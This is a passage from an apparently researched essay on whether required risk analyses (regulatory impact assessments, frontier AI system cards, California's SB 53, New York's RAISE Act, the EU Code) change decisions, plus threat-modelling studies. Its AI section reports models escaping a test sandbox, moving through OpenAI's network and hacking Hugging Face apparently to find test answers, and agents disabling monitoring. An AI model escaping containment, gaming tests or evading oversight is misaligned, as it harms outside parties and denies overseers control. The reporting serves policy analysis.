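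Hahn and Tetlock looked for evidence of how analysis affected regulatory decisions. In 12 case studies, EPA economists reported that analysis had lowered the cost of every rule and raised the benefits of five. They were judging their own work, though, and some said that analysis settled details such as how strict to be without changing how officials saw the problem. Scott Farrow's statistical study of 69 proposed rules from 1967 to 1991 was less encouraging. It tested whether government reviewers tended to reject the rules that cost the most per life saved. Rejected rules cost only slightly more per life saved than accepted ones, and final rules were no better value than the proposals.

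Hahn and Tetlock concluded that analysis had probably helped in particular cases, but that there was little compelling evidence of a large overall effect. They still supported requiring it. Assessing 100 major rules cost roughly $72 million a year, and Hahn and Tetlock calculated that stopping only the rules whose own assessments showed a net loss would have saved more than $250 million a year. Officials may also drop bad ideas because they expect someone to check the figures, an effect that studies of published rules cannot detect.

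That comparison relies on the assessments being right. The US budget office compared predictions with later estimates for 47 rules and found that officials overestimated benefits much more often than they underestimated them. For a 1987 rule on formaldehyde in workplaces, they overestimated the benefits at least tenfold and the costs twofold. The sample wasn't random, and a later study found that changing a few of the rules in it could reverse the conclusion.

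### The case of leaded petrol

The Reagan administration took office in 1981 planning to scrap the limits on lead in petrol. In 1985 the EPA instead ordered refiners to cut lead from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.1 by the start of 1986.

EPA analysts first made a quick estimate, which showed benefits so far above costs that the agency organised a fuller study. That study estimated the effects of a stricter limit on lead in petrol over four years, in 1983 dollars. Lower blood pressure in adults would be worth more than $18 billion in avoided medical costs, lost wages and deaths. Treating and teaching fewer children with dangerous amounts of lead in their blood would save almost $2 billion, and less damage to engines and exhausts would save about $3 billion. Another $600 million would come from drivers no longer ruining their cars' pollution controls by using leaded petrol in cars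 built for unleaded. The analysts estimated the costs at less than $2 billion, using a computer model of the refining industry.

Even without the blood-pressure benefit, which was the largest, the rule's other benefits add up to about $5.6 billion, nearly three times the costs. The analysts also found that letting refiners earn credits for cutting lead early and use them later would reduce costs by a further $200 million.

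Christopher DeMuth, who oversaw the review at the budget office, later recalled that "a very fine piece of analysis persuaded everyone" that lead was far more harmful than they had thought. His account is better evidence than most because his administration had wanted the opposite result, although a former head of regulatory review has reason to credit analysis. Hahn and Tetlock call the analysis's role important, "if not pivotal". The assessment passed the third test of effect, since officials changed both the rule's strictness and its design. Unlike many assessments, it dealt with a measurable harm and reached officials before they had committed themselves to a final rule.

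### The case of catfish

In 2008 Congress moved the inspection of catfish plants to the Department of Agriculture through an amendment to the farm bill. Ellig reports that Congress held no hearing or floor debate on the amendment, and that nobody produced a scientific finding to support it. When the department wrote the rule, its risk assessment identified only one salmonella outbreak in the previous 20 years that catfish might have caused.

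The impact assessment for the US Department of Agriculture's catfish inspection rule predicted that inspection would prevent more salmonella cases than anyone had ever linked to catfish. The estimate was based on the assumption that catfish carry salmonella as often as chicken does. The department finalised the rule in 2015, and the Senate voted to overturn it the following May.

The officials had little choice about whether to write the rule, so an honest assessment might not have stopped it, but legislators would have learned from it that they had ordered an expensive answer to a very small problem. Sally Katzen, a former head of OIRA, complained that agencies "too often" analyse rules after deciding on them. Ellig also cites evidence that assessments were weaker than usual for urgent rules on presidents' main priorities (homeland security under Bush and health care under Obama). OIRA can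 hardly threaten to return a rule that the White House wants.

### Whether earlier and longer review helps

Ellig and Fike used 71 of the scored rules to test whether earlier and stronger review was associated with better assessments. They recorded what each agency had done before publishing its proposal and how long OIRA had taken to review it.

The associations in their 2013 draft are large. A rule with an earlier published proposal had a 92% chance of an above-average score, compared with 46% for a rule without one. A rule on which OIRA spent 42 days longer than usual had a 77% chance of an above-average score. When a career official was temporarily running OIRA, a rule had a 3% chance of scoring in the top quarter, compared with 22% under a political appointee. These estimates control for the type of rule, the administration and other factors, but some rest on few cases; only nine rules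 had an earlier proposal.

The direction of cause is uncertain. OIRA may take longer over a thorough assessment because there is more to read, or controversial rules may attract both better analysis and slower review. The final version (Ellig and Fike, 2016) added a statistical method meant to separate cause from effect, and the results were similar for most measures. Consulting state governments, asking the public for comments before the proposal and using advisory committees were all associated with better assessments. The draft had found no such association for committees, so that result seems fragile. Public meetings with interested groups before the proposal were associated with worse assessments, perhaps because officials settled matters in person and wrote less down.

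These studies measure the quality of assessments, so they support the view that review improves the assessments but can't show that it improves the rules.

### Rules without a full assessment

Reviewing impact assessments can't improve a rule if officials don't write one. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, including a delay to the duties on high-risk systems. It published a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were targeted and technical, so the Scrutiny Board had no assessment to review. Digital-rights groups objected. A full assessment would have had to compare companies' savings from the delay with the effect on people of waiting longer for the law's protections.

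In the same month, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission had committed maladministration by taking shortcuts to rush through several earlier proposals, including one on companies' sustainability reporting. The finding doesn't cover the AI proposal, but it concerns the same practice of treating a full assessment as optional when the Commission is in a hurry.

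The United States has extended regulatory review to more agencies while narrowing what it counts. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, which had long been exempt, to send their significant rules to OIRA for review. The previous month he had ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one and to keep the total cost of new rules below zero. This limit leaves out benefits, so a rule that costs $1 billion and brings $10 billion in benefits counts only as a cost. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, citing uncertainty. Air-pollution rules had accounted for roughly half of the measured benefits of major US rules from 1996 to 2006, so assessments could now leave out a large part of the benefits they used to count.

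### Lessons for technical documents

Graders could apply the Mercatus method to security sections with little change, and it would distinguish sections that analyse a threat from those that only name it. They could also keep its criterion on use by requiring authors to state what they changed because of the analysis, so that readers could at least see which sections had led to no changes. However, the court evidence suggests that authors may not disclose that they relied on an analysis if reviewers punish weak analysis only when someone admits to relying on it.

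The results on timing also fit technical work. The petrol analysis arrived while officials could still tighten the rule, and a protocol is also easier to change before products depend on it. Concentrating effort on the riskiest documents makes sense too. American agencies write full assessments for a small fraction of their rules, and the EU's best assessments were for its most expensive proposals. A conference or standards body that requires the same section from everyone leaves its reviewers less time for the riskiest documents.

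The arithmetic of impact assessments is harder to apply to threat analysis. Doctors can measure the rate at which lead harms blood vessels, and a rule doesn't change that rate. Attackers look for ways around a rule, so how often an attack happened last year is a poor guide to how often it will happen after the designer blocks one route. A designer can still compare alternatives, as Knock's designer did, but any dollar figure for the harm avoided would be mostly guesswork.

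A government rule also binds everyone it covers, so a better rule changes what companies must do, whereas an improved protocol helps only those who adopt it. Volunteers usually write a protocol's analysis, with far less than $700,000 to spend. However, protocol designers rarely have to carry out a legislature's choice. More often, the software that people already use limits what they can do.

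## Safety reports on frontier AI models under company policy and law

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, write their own safety analyses and decide whether those analyses justify a release, whereas the US budget office checks agencies' impact assessments. The European Union and California now require the largest developers to produce safety analyses, and New York will from 1 January 2027. None of the three requires an official to approve the analysis before the model is released.

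### Frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on the worst harms its models might cause. It lists dangers such as help with biological weapons, sets the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, and specifies the safeguards the company must then have in place. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

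A system card applies the framework to one model. It typically reports tests of dangerous abilities, tests of whether the model deceives people or ignores instructions, the safeguards the company added, and the risks that remain. The framework therefore serves much the same purpose as a threat model, and if it omits a danger, the company's cards will probably omit it too.

### GPT-6 Astra, from threat to release

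OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the system card, OpenAI (2026) rated it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without a human directing each step.

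This definition covers what the model can do but not who would use it. The safeguards better indicate which attackers OpenAI had in mind. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and monitoring. Encryption protects against thieves who want to run the model without restrictions. Isolation also protects outsiders from the model itself, a serious concern because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and hacked another company two months earlier.

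Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of the ability to exploit software flaws, and did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The perfect score shows only that ExploitBench was too easy to find the model's limit. OpenAI's own staff had to judge whether such scores supported a claim about "many well-protected systems".

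OpenAI then released Astra to the public, letting ordinary users have it review code for security flaws but not create exploits. Before the release, OpenAI had announced that a group of testers would get the advanced abilities first and that Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, would follow.

The card was specific to its subject, and the restrictions match the danger it describes. This is some evidence of a changed design, the third test of effect, because a developer would have little reason to block exploit creation in a model that was bad at it. But testing the model may have influenced the release even if the written card added nothing. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model rated Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI decided which safeguards were adequate, so the rating led to further work but not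 to outside review.

System cards also change after publication, unlike RFCs. On 22 September OpenAI added a note about updated alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Updating the card keeps the analysis current, but it also lets a new product reach users with an appendix to an existing report instead of a report of its own.

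### A safeguard that lasted two days

Anthropic changed a safeguard soon after publishing a system card. On 9 June 2026 it released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The card disclosed that Anthropic had limited the model's effectiveness on requests to help build competing frontier models. According to a reader's quotation in *System Card*, a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, this safeguard "will not be visible to the user". Users would therefore have been unable to tell whether an answer had been deliberately weakened.

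The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is dated 11 June. A fuller copy from Anthropic shows that the company had replaced the hidden limit with a safeguard that sends such requests to an Opus model, from another of its model lines. Anthropic also removed wording that had distinguished this safeguard from the others, which suggests that it was no longer hidden.

The timing makes it likely that readers' objections prompted the change, though a two-day gap can't prove it. If they did, disclosure worked much as its defenders hope. Technically skilled readers found one sentence in a long document and objected at once, and the company could change its product quickly. Standards writers could not have changed a published internet standard that quickly.

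### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The duties began in August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the European Commission.

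The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign have to show compliance another way. The code's safety chapter requires a framework and, for each model, a Safety and Security Model Report. Signatories must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, they must develop scenarios for how the harm could happen, which amounts to a required threat model.

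The signatory must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. This requirement is harder to meet with boilerplate than a request to "discuss" risk, because readers can later check whether those conditions have arisen. The report must include random samples of the model's test outputs, so that readers need not rely on the developer's summary alone.

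The report's main reader is the Commission's AI Office. A signatory normally sends the report by the time the model goes on the market, but may take up to 15 more working days if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim version. The public gets at most a summary. The Commission can't block a release in advance, but it can demand information, test the model itself, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine appears to have become public in the first four months of enforcement.

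### What California requires

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and comply with a framework on catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

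When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Normally every three months, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from using its models internally. These summaries stay confidential.

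The law sets no minimum quality for the analysis, but it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU's 3% would be $15 million. California's D in the author's-choice model is therefore small, at least for a single violation.

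SB 53 came after the governor had vetoed a stronger bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, amendments softened it further by lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million, adding the good-faith exception, and taking internal-use assessments out of public view. Legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that without audits, catching a company that breaks its promises would depend largely on an insider speaking up. The law protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

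SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework but lets it rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Models below the law's computing threshold can also be dangerous. If better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations, that model may fall outside the law. From 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year, which may give the legislature a chance to fix this.

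### What New York will require

New York's RAISE Act copies much of California's SB 53. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the act, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while SB 53 requires them to describe only how they approach it. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. A developer's first violation can now cost it $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The final act omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

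Large developers will need a current disclosure statement on file with a new state office before they can develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and doesn't have to contain any analysis of risk, so filing it doesn't amount to a risk review. The office can ask for more by making rules, so it could later bring the requirement closer to a review.

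| Report | Who reads it | Can a reader stop a release? | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | Not in advance, but the Commission can order a restriction or recall | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California transparency report | Anyone | No | $1 million per violation |
| California internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | No | $1 million per violation |
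| New York transparency report, from 2027 | Anyone | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI asked the state to treat companies that had signed the EU Code as compliant with the state's requirements. SB 53 doesn't do this. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, but not a European one.

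### Published rules for model behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave, including whose instructions take priority and what to refuse. The case for a security section applies to these specifications too, because a badly written rule could affect every conversation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't mention such documents or require a threat analysis of them. The EU Code requires the Model Report to include or link to the developer's specification of intended behaviour, but doesn't require an analysis of how the specification could fail or be exploited. The two companies' documents contain some of this analysis anyway. The Model Spec lists misaligned goals, errors in carrying out a task, and harmful instructions as risks, and explains how its rules respond to each. Anthropic's constitution emphasises human oversight because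 training may have given the model bad values without anyone noticing. The companies include these passages voluntarily, and no outside reviewer has to approve them.

### The incident that the reporting rule missed

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure how well its models could hack. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently in search of the test answers.

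According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI linked it to its own test. The attack reached five customer datasets.

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Under the law's definitions, most kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but excludes tests designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED reads this as an express exclusion of OpenAI's test, but a lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. Even then,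 OpenAI would have had to report only if the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

SB 53 required OpenAI to have analysed the general danger, since the company's framework had to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The test environment still failed, and the public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators rather than from a legally required report.

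On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's request that developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. In September, according to Forkast, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent risk assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

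### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 was that a company had violated its own framework. In February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and the framework required protections against a high-risk model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI replied that these protections applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

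This dispute shows a problem with requiring companies to follow their own policies. Companies have a reason to make vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break and easier for a prosecutor to prove broken. Larger penalties strengthen that reason. A regulator could reduce this incentive by judging the framework itself, but SB 53 does not assign anyone to do so.

The main enforcement case began with the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena of OpenAI at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November. The caption of the office's complaint (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*) cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair-competition law covers any unlawful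 business practice, so a claim under it can also rest on breaches of other laws.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control, broke its internal policies, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations. If Bonta wins, old consumer law will have done more than the new reporting law to hold a company to its safety statements.

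The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is taking a similar approach. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency had sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). The FTC doesn't review system cards before release, but it can later compare them with internal records, which ordinary readers can't do. Congress could create a more direct duty, but a comprehensive AI bill had not passed by mid-November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026).

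### Outside grades

Several research groups grade what developers publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how each builds its models, what the models can do, and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from stricter indicators and newly included companies, so it doesn't prove that the same companies became 18 points less transparent. Like the checklists for impact assessments, the index measures whether a company disclosed something, not whether its analysis was right.

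*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 deployed agents and draws on public documents and correspondence with developers. Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and there was no information on testing by outsiders for 23. The underlying models may have system cards, but these can't cover everything that developers add by giving the models tools and permissions.

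*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks, which are company policies rather than reports, against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practice from all 12 would have reached only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, or to say what capability would make them pause development. Outsiders can't show that a company has exceeded its limit if it hasn't stated one, though companies might reply that nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably yet.

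The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine companies twice a year. According to KQED, its latest index before the July attack found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds. This suggests that companies may keep a written commitment only until it becomes a burden. All the 2025 scores came before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline for judging the law but no evidence of what it has changed.

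### When a company acts on its analysis

The strongest case of a developer acting on its own analysis is Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, to find and fix flaws in their own software. Faegre Drinker reports that two months later Anthropic extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. No law required the restriction, and Anthropic gave up immediate sales to the general public.

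An outside review of the public evidence, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), partly supports the decision. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A limited launch can also bring a company publicity, so safety may not have been the only motive. Whatever the motive, the action matched the analysis, which researchers cannot show for most security sections.

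The restriction on this class of model was short. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone, with safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Three days later it suspended access to the new models, saying that the US government had cited national security. So a government can stop a release, but here it used its security powers after launch rather than rejecting a system card. By 1 September Anthropic was again releasing a model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, described in its *System Card* (2026).

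Outside testing also supported OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, and did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the test was somewhat easier than a real attack on a well-defended company.

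The institute concluded that the results support the rating. Companies have a commercial reason to underrate danger, but this independent tester found no sign that OpenAI had done so. However, the institute ran the models with OpenAI's safeguards off, so its tests measured how much the safeguards have to prevent and did not test whether they work. The institute's result also came out almost three months after OpenAI released Astra, too late to inform the release decision.

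### Whether legal duties make reports franker

Supporters of legal reporting duties can point to the weaknesses of voluntary disclosure. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that have disclosed models escaping from tests, but others may have had escapes they didn't disclose. A voluntary system makes honest companies look more dangerous than those that stay silent. If every developer had to report, a disclosure would be weaker evidence that a company was more careless than its rivals. A ban on false statements and protection for whistleblowers also make it riskier for a company to leave out something its employees know.

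The opposing argument is that lawyers will read each published sentence as possible evidence. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, made over nearly a decade, as part of its case that the attack was predictable. Boone reports that it also cites two disclosures from the autumn, that agents inside OpenAI had been able to disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Legal departments may therefore advise researchers to publish less. SB 53 allows a company to redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety if it describes and justifies the omission.

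Counts of lost-control incidents are the best available evidence on whether legal demands produce fuller disclosure than voluntary reporting, and they support both sides. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 such incidents to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Although the two counts may define an incident differently, the legal demand produced a number about three times as high as voluntary publication had. But California Attorney General Rob Bonta also complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered the subpoenas mostly with public material.

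Confidential reporting might avoid some of this conflict, because a developer can admit more to a regulator than to the public. The EU's Model Reports and California's internal-use summaries both rely on that idea. CalMatters (2025) reports criticism that California's transparency measures do not give the public full visibility. Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether the Office of Emergency Services reads them or acts on them. From 2027, the office must publish anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Those totals would not include the attack on Hugging Face under the present definition of a critical safety incident.

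## Experiments that make people analyse risks

Readers can't tell from a published safety report what its authors would have done if nobody had required it. Researchers can get closer to an answer by asking people to analyse risks and measuring what they find, write and change. Most of these studies are small and several have no comparison group, but they measure things that researchers can't learn by counting published text.

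### How many threats people find

STRIDE is a method Microsoft uses to find threats to its own products. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorised access). The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through a system, notes which kinds of threat apply to each part, and works through a checklist for each. For example, a customer is open to spoofing and repudiation, while a program running on a server is open to all six.

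Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, taught STRIDE to 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed an online newspaper system used by journalists, advertisers and subscribers. They had 7.5 hours of lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish, and the course's projects counted for about half of the final grade. Two security experts decided which threats in the STRIDE checklists applied to the system and marked each team's report against them.

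The average team reported 26 threats, of which 21 were correct, and overlooked about 39, so it found 36% of the threats that applied. The best team found 53 and missed 2, while the worst found 8 and missed 52. Teams spent 25 hours on average, roughly half of it writing up threats they had found, and those that spent longer didn't find more. In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system with login and access controls, and the share of threats found fell to 31%. If specification authors also find 36%, the illustrative calculation that multiplied three halves gives a 9% reduction in harm instead of 12.5%.

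The students rated each step of STRIDE as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues concluded that they didn't realise how much they had missed. Teams that had more difficulty identifying threats tended to find more of them. A completed checklist can therefore give an author false confidence. The students missed almost three times as many denial-of-service threats as they found, and RFC 8342 also omits denial of service.

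These figures measure how well students covered the STRIDE checklists. A trivial threat counts as much as a serious one, and a threat that isn't in the checklists earns no credit. Professionals might do better, although the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly had two hours at most. No team analysed the system without STRIDE, so the study can't show how much the method helped. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes the figures as similar to those from later work on versions of STRIDE.

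An author with limited time also needs to find the serious threats first. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) is an industrial case study that compared a technique that considers risk at the start with one that leaves it until the end. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and described attacks in more detail. The others found more threats of medium and low priority and finished early. Productivity was the same for both techniques, so a count of threats per hour would not have shown the difference. Because this was a case study, the difference may come from the people in each group rather than the technique.

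The third year of the STRIDE study offers some evidence that analysis changes a design. Four teams wrote requirements for login and access control before the STRIDE analysis and again afterwards. At first, all four assumed that some kind of login existed, although the assignment had asked them to specify it. Afterwards they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, encrypted channels to carry them, sessions that expire, and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. They also required the system to prove its identity to customers. Knock's designer made several of the same changes. The sample was small, and without a comparison group, some of the improvement may have come from a second attempt at the same problem.

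### Threat modelling at New York's cyber defence organisation

Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, in *The Battle for New York*, studied whether threat modelling changes what an organisation does. In 2017 they trained 25 of the 67 employees of New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's networks. None of the 25 had practical experience of threat modelling. After a one-hour class, each had a one-hour individual session to apply a method from military planning to their own job. In this method, the employee names the asset that everything else depends on, works out what it needs to function, asks what could make each need fail and who could cause that, and then writes a defence plan.

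The employees took 37 minutes on average and proposed 147 defences. By their own account, a third of these were new and another 31% improved on existing measures. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would deal with the threats, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out. One security analyst knew the system well, but their plan included boilerplate: "Better change control. Better roll back procedures."

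Thirty days later, 21 employees reported that they had put at least one of their defences in place, and 20 were using ideas from the method in their daily work. Of the five who weren't, four said they were too busy with urgent tasks.

Within 120 days the organisation had adopted eight new kinds of protection from the plans, and Stevens and colleagues could measure the results of three. The organisation tried a second login step on 80 accounts, and it stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. New monitoring software on 1,331 machines detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical. In a 24-hour trial, the organisation invited outside researchers to look for flaws, and they found three in a public web server.

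Stevens and colleagues followed the analysis through to attacks on a live network, so their study comes closer than most to the fourth test of effect, reduced harm. But they had no comparison group, and nobody had monitored those 1,331 machines before, so there is no earlier count to compare with the 541 attempts detected. Detecting an attempt does not necessarily prevent a loss, although the engineer in charge said that every one could have led to a successful attack or an outage. The employees had volunteered, and staff tracked the new defences on a board of urgent priorities. These conditions may have mattered as much as the method.

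Many of the defences were ordinary advice, such as the second login step, and a consultant with a checklist might have recommended them too. Stevens and colleagues consider this finding important because the organisation already complied with federal, state and local standards and still lacked these measures. The employees' organisation could change the systems they had analysed, whereas people who write security sections can often only advise the programmers and administrators who will build and run the protocol.

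### Reviewers who control the money

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review examines proposals for AI research grants, and the funding programme releases the money only after the review is complete. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year. Each applicant wrote at least a page on the project's risks to society. Two or more academics from different fields read the statement, and the panel could approve it, ask for a response or, as a last resort, recommend against funding. The funding programme made the final decision.

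Early statements often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require applicants to state principles for reducing each risk and the specific design decisions that followed from them. One team wanted to build a sensor for detecting stress at work and wrote that it would take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific features, the researchers described how they would protect the data and promised to explain the sensor's privacy protections in every paper from the project. After reviewers asked another team whether its AI tutor would replace teachers, the team committed to designing it for use with a teacher in the room.

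The panel reviewed six large proposals and 35 small ones. It asked for a response on all the large ones and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Lead researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and in 58% of the responses they said the review had influenced their project's design. If the review influenced none of the small projects that didn't answer, the share would be about 38% of all 35.

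Interviews gave a lower figure for definite changes. Four of 16 researchers could name a specific change they had made, and two of those changes were significant. One engineer's team had made privacy its main research question. Six others expected an effect but were at too early a stage to identify one.

The panel's comments are firmer evidence that applicants miss risks. Panel members raised new risks on 26 of the 35 small projects, including 18 of the 25 that they approved without asking for a response. But some of these risks may have been minor, and Bernstein and colleagues couldn't establish what applicants would have done without the review, because the study had no comparison group and some applicants had chosen the programme because of the review. Applicants may also have been reluctant to criticise a panel that had just cleared their grants.

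In the author's-choice model, holding back a grant makes D large, and reading every proposal the programme wants to fund raises p. At NeurIPS in 2020, by contrast, hardly any papers reached the ethics advisers. One Stanford engineer said the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology to avoid embarrassing itself in front of the programme's panel. There is little evidence of this kind for conferences. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* notes that earlier studies looked at single review cycles or at ethical practice in general, and did not examine whether ethics reviews shape research.

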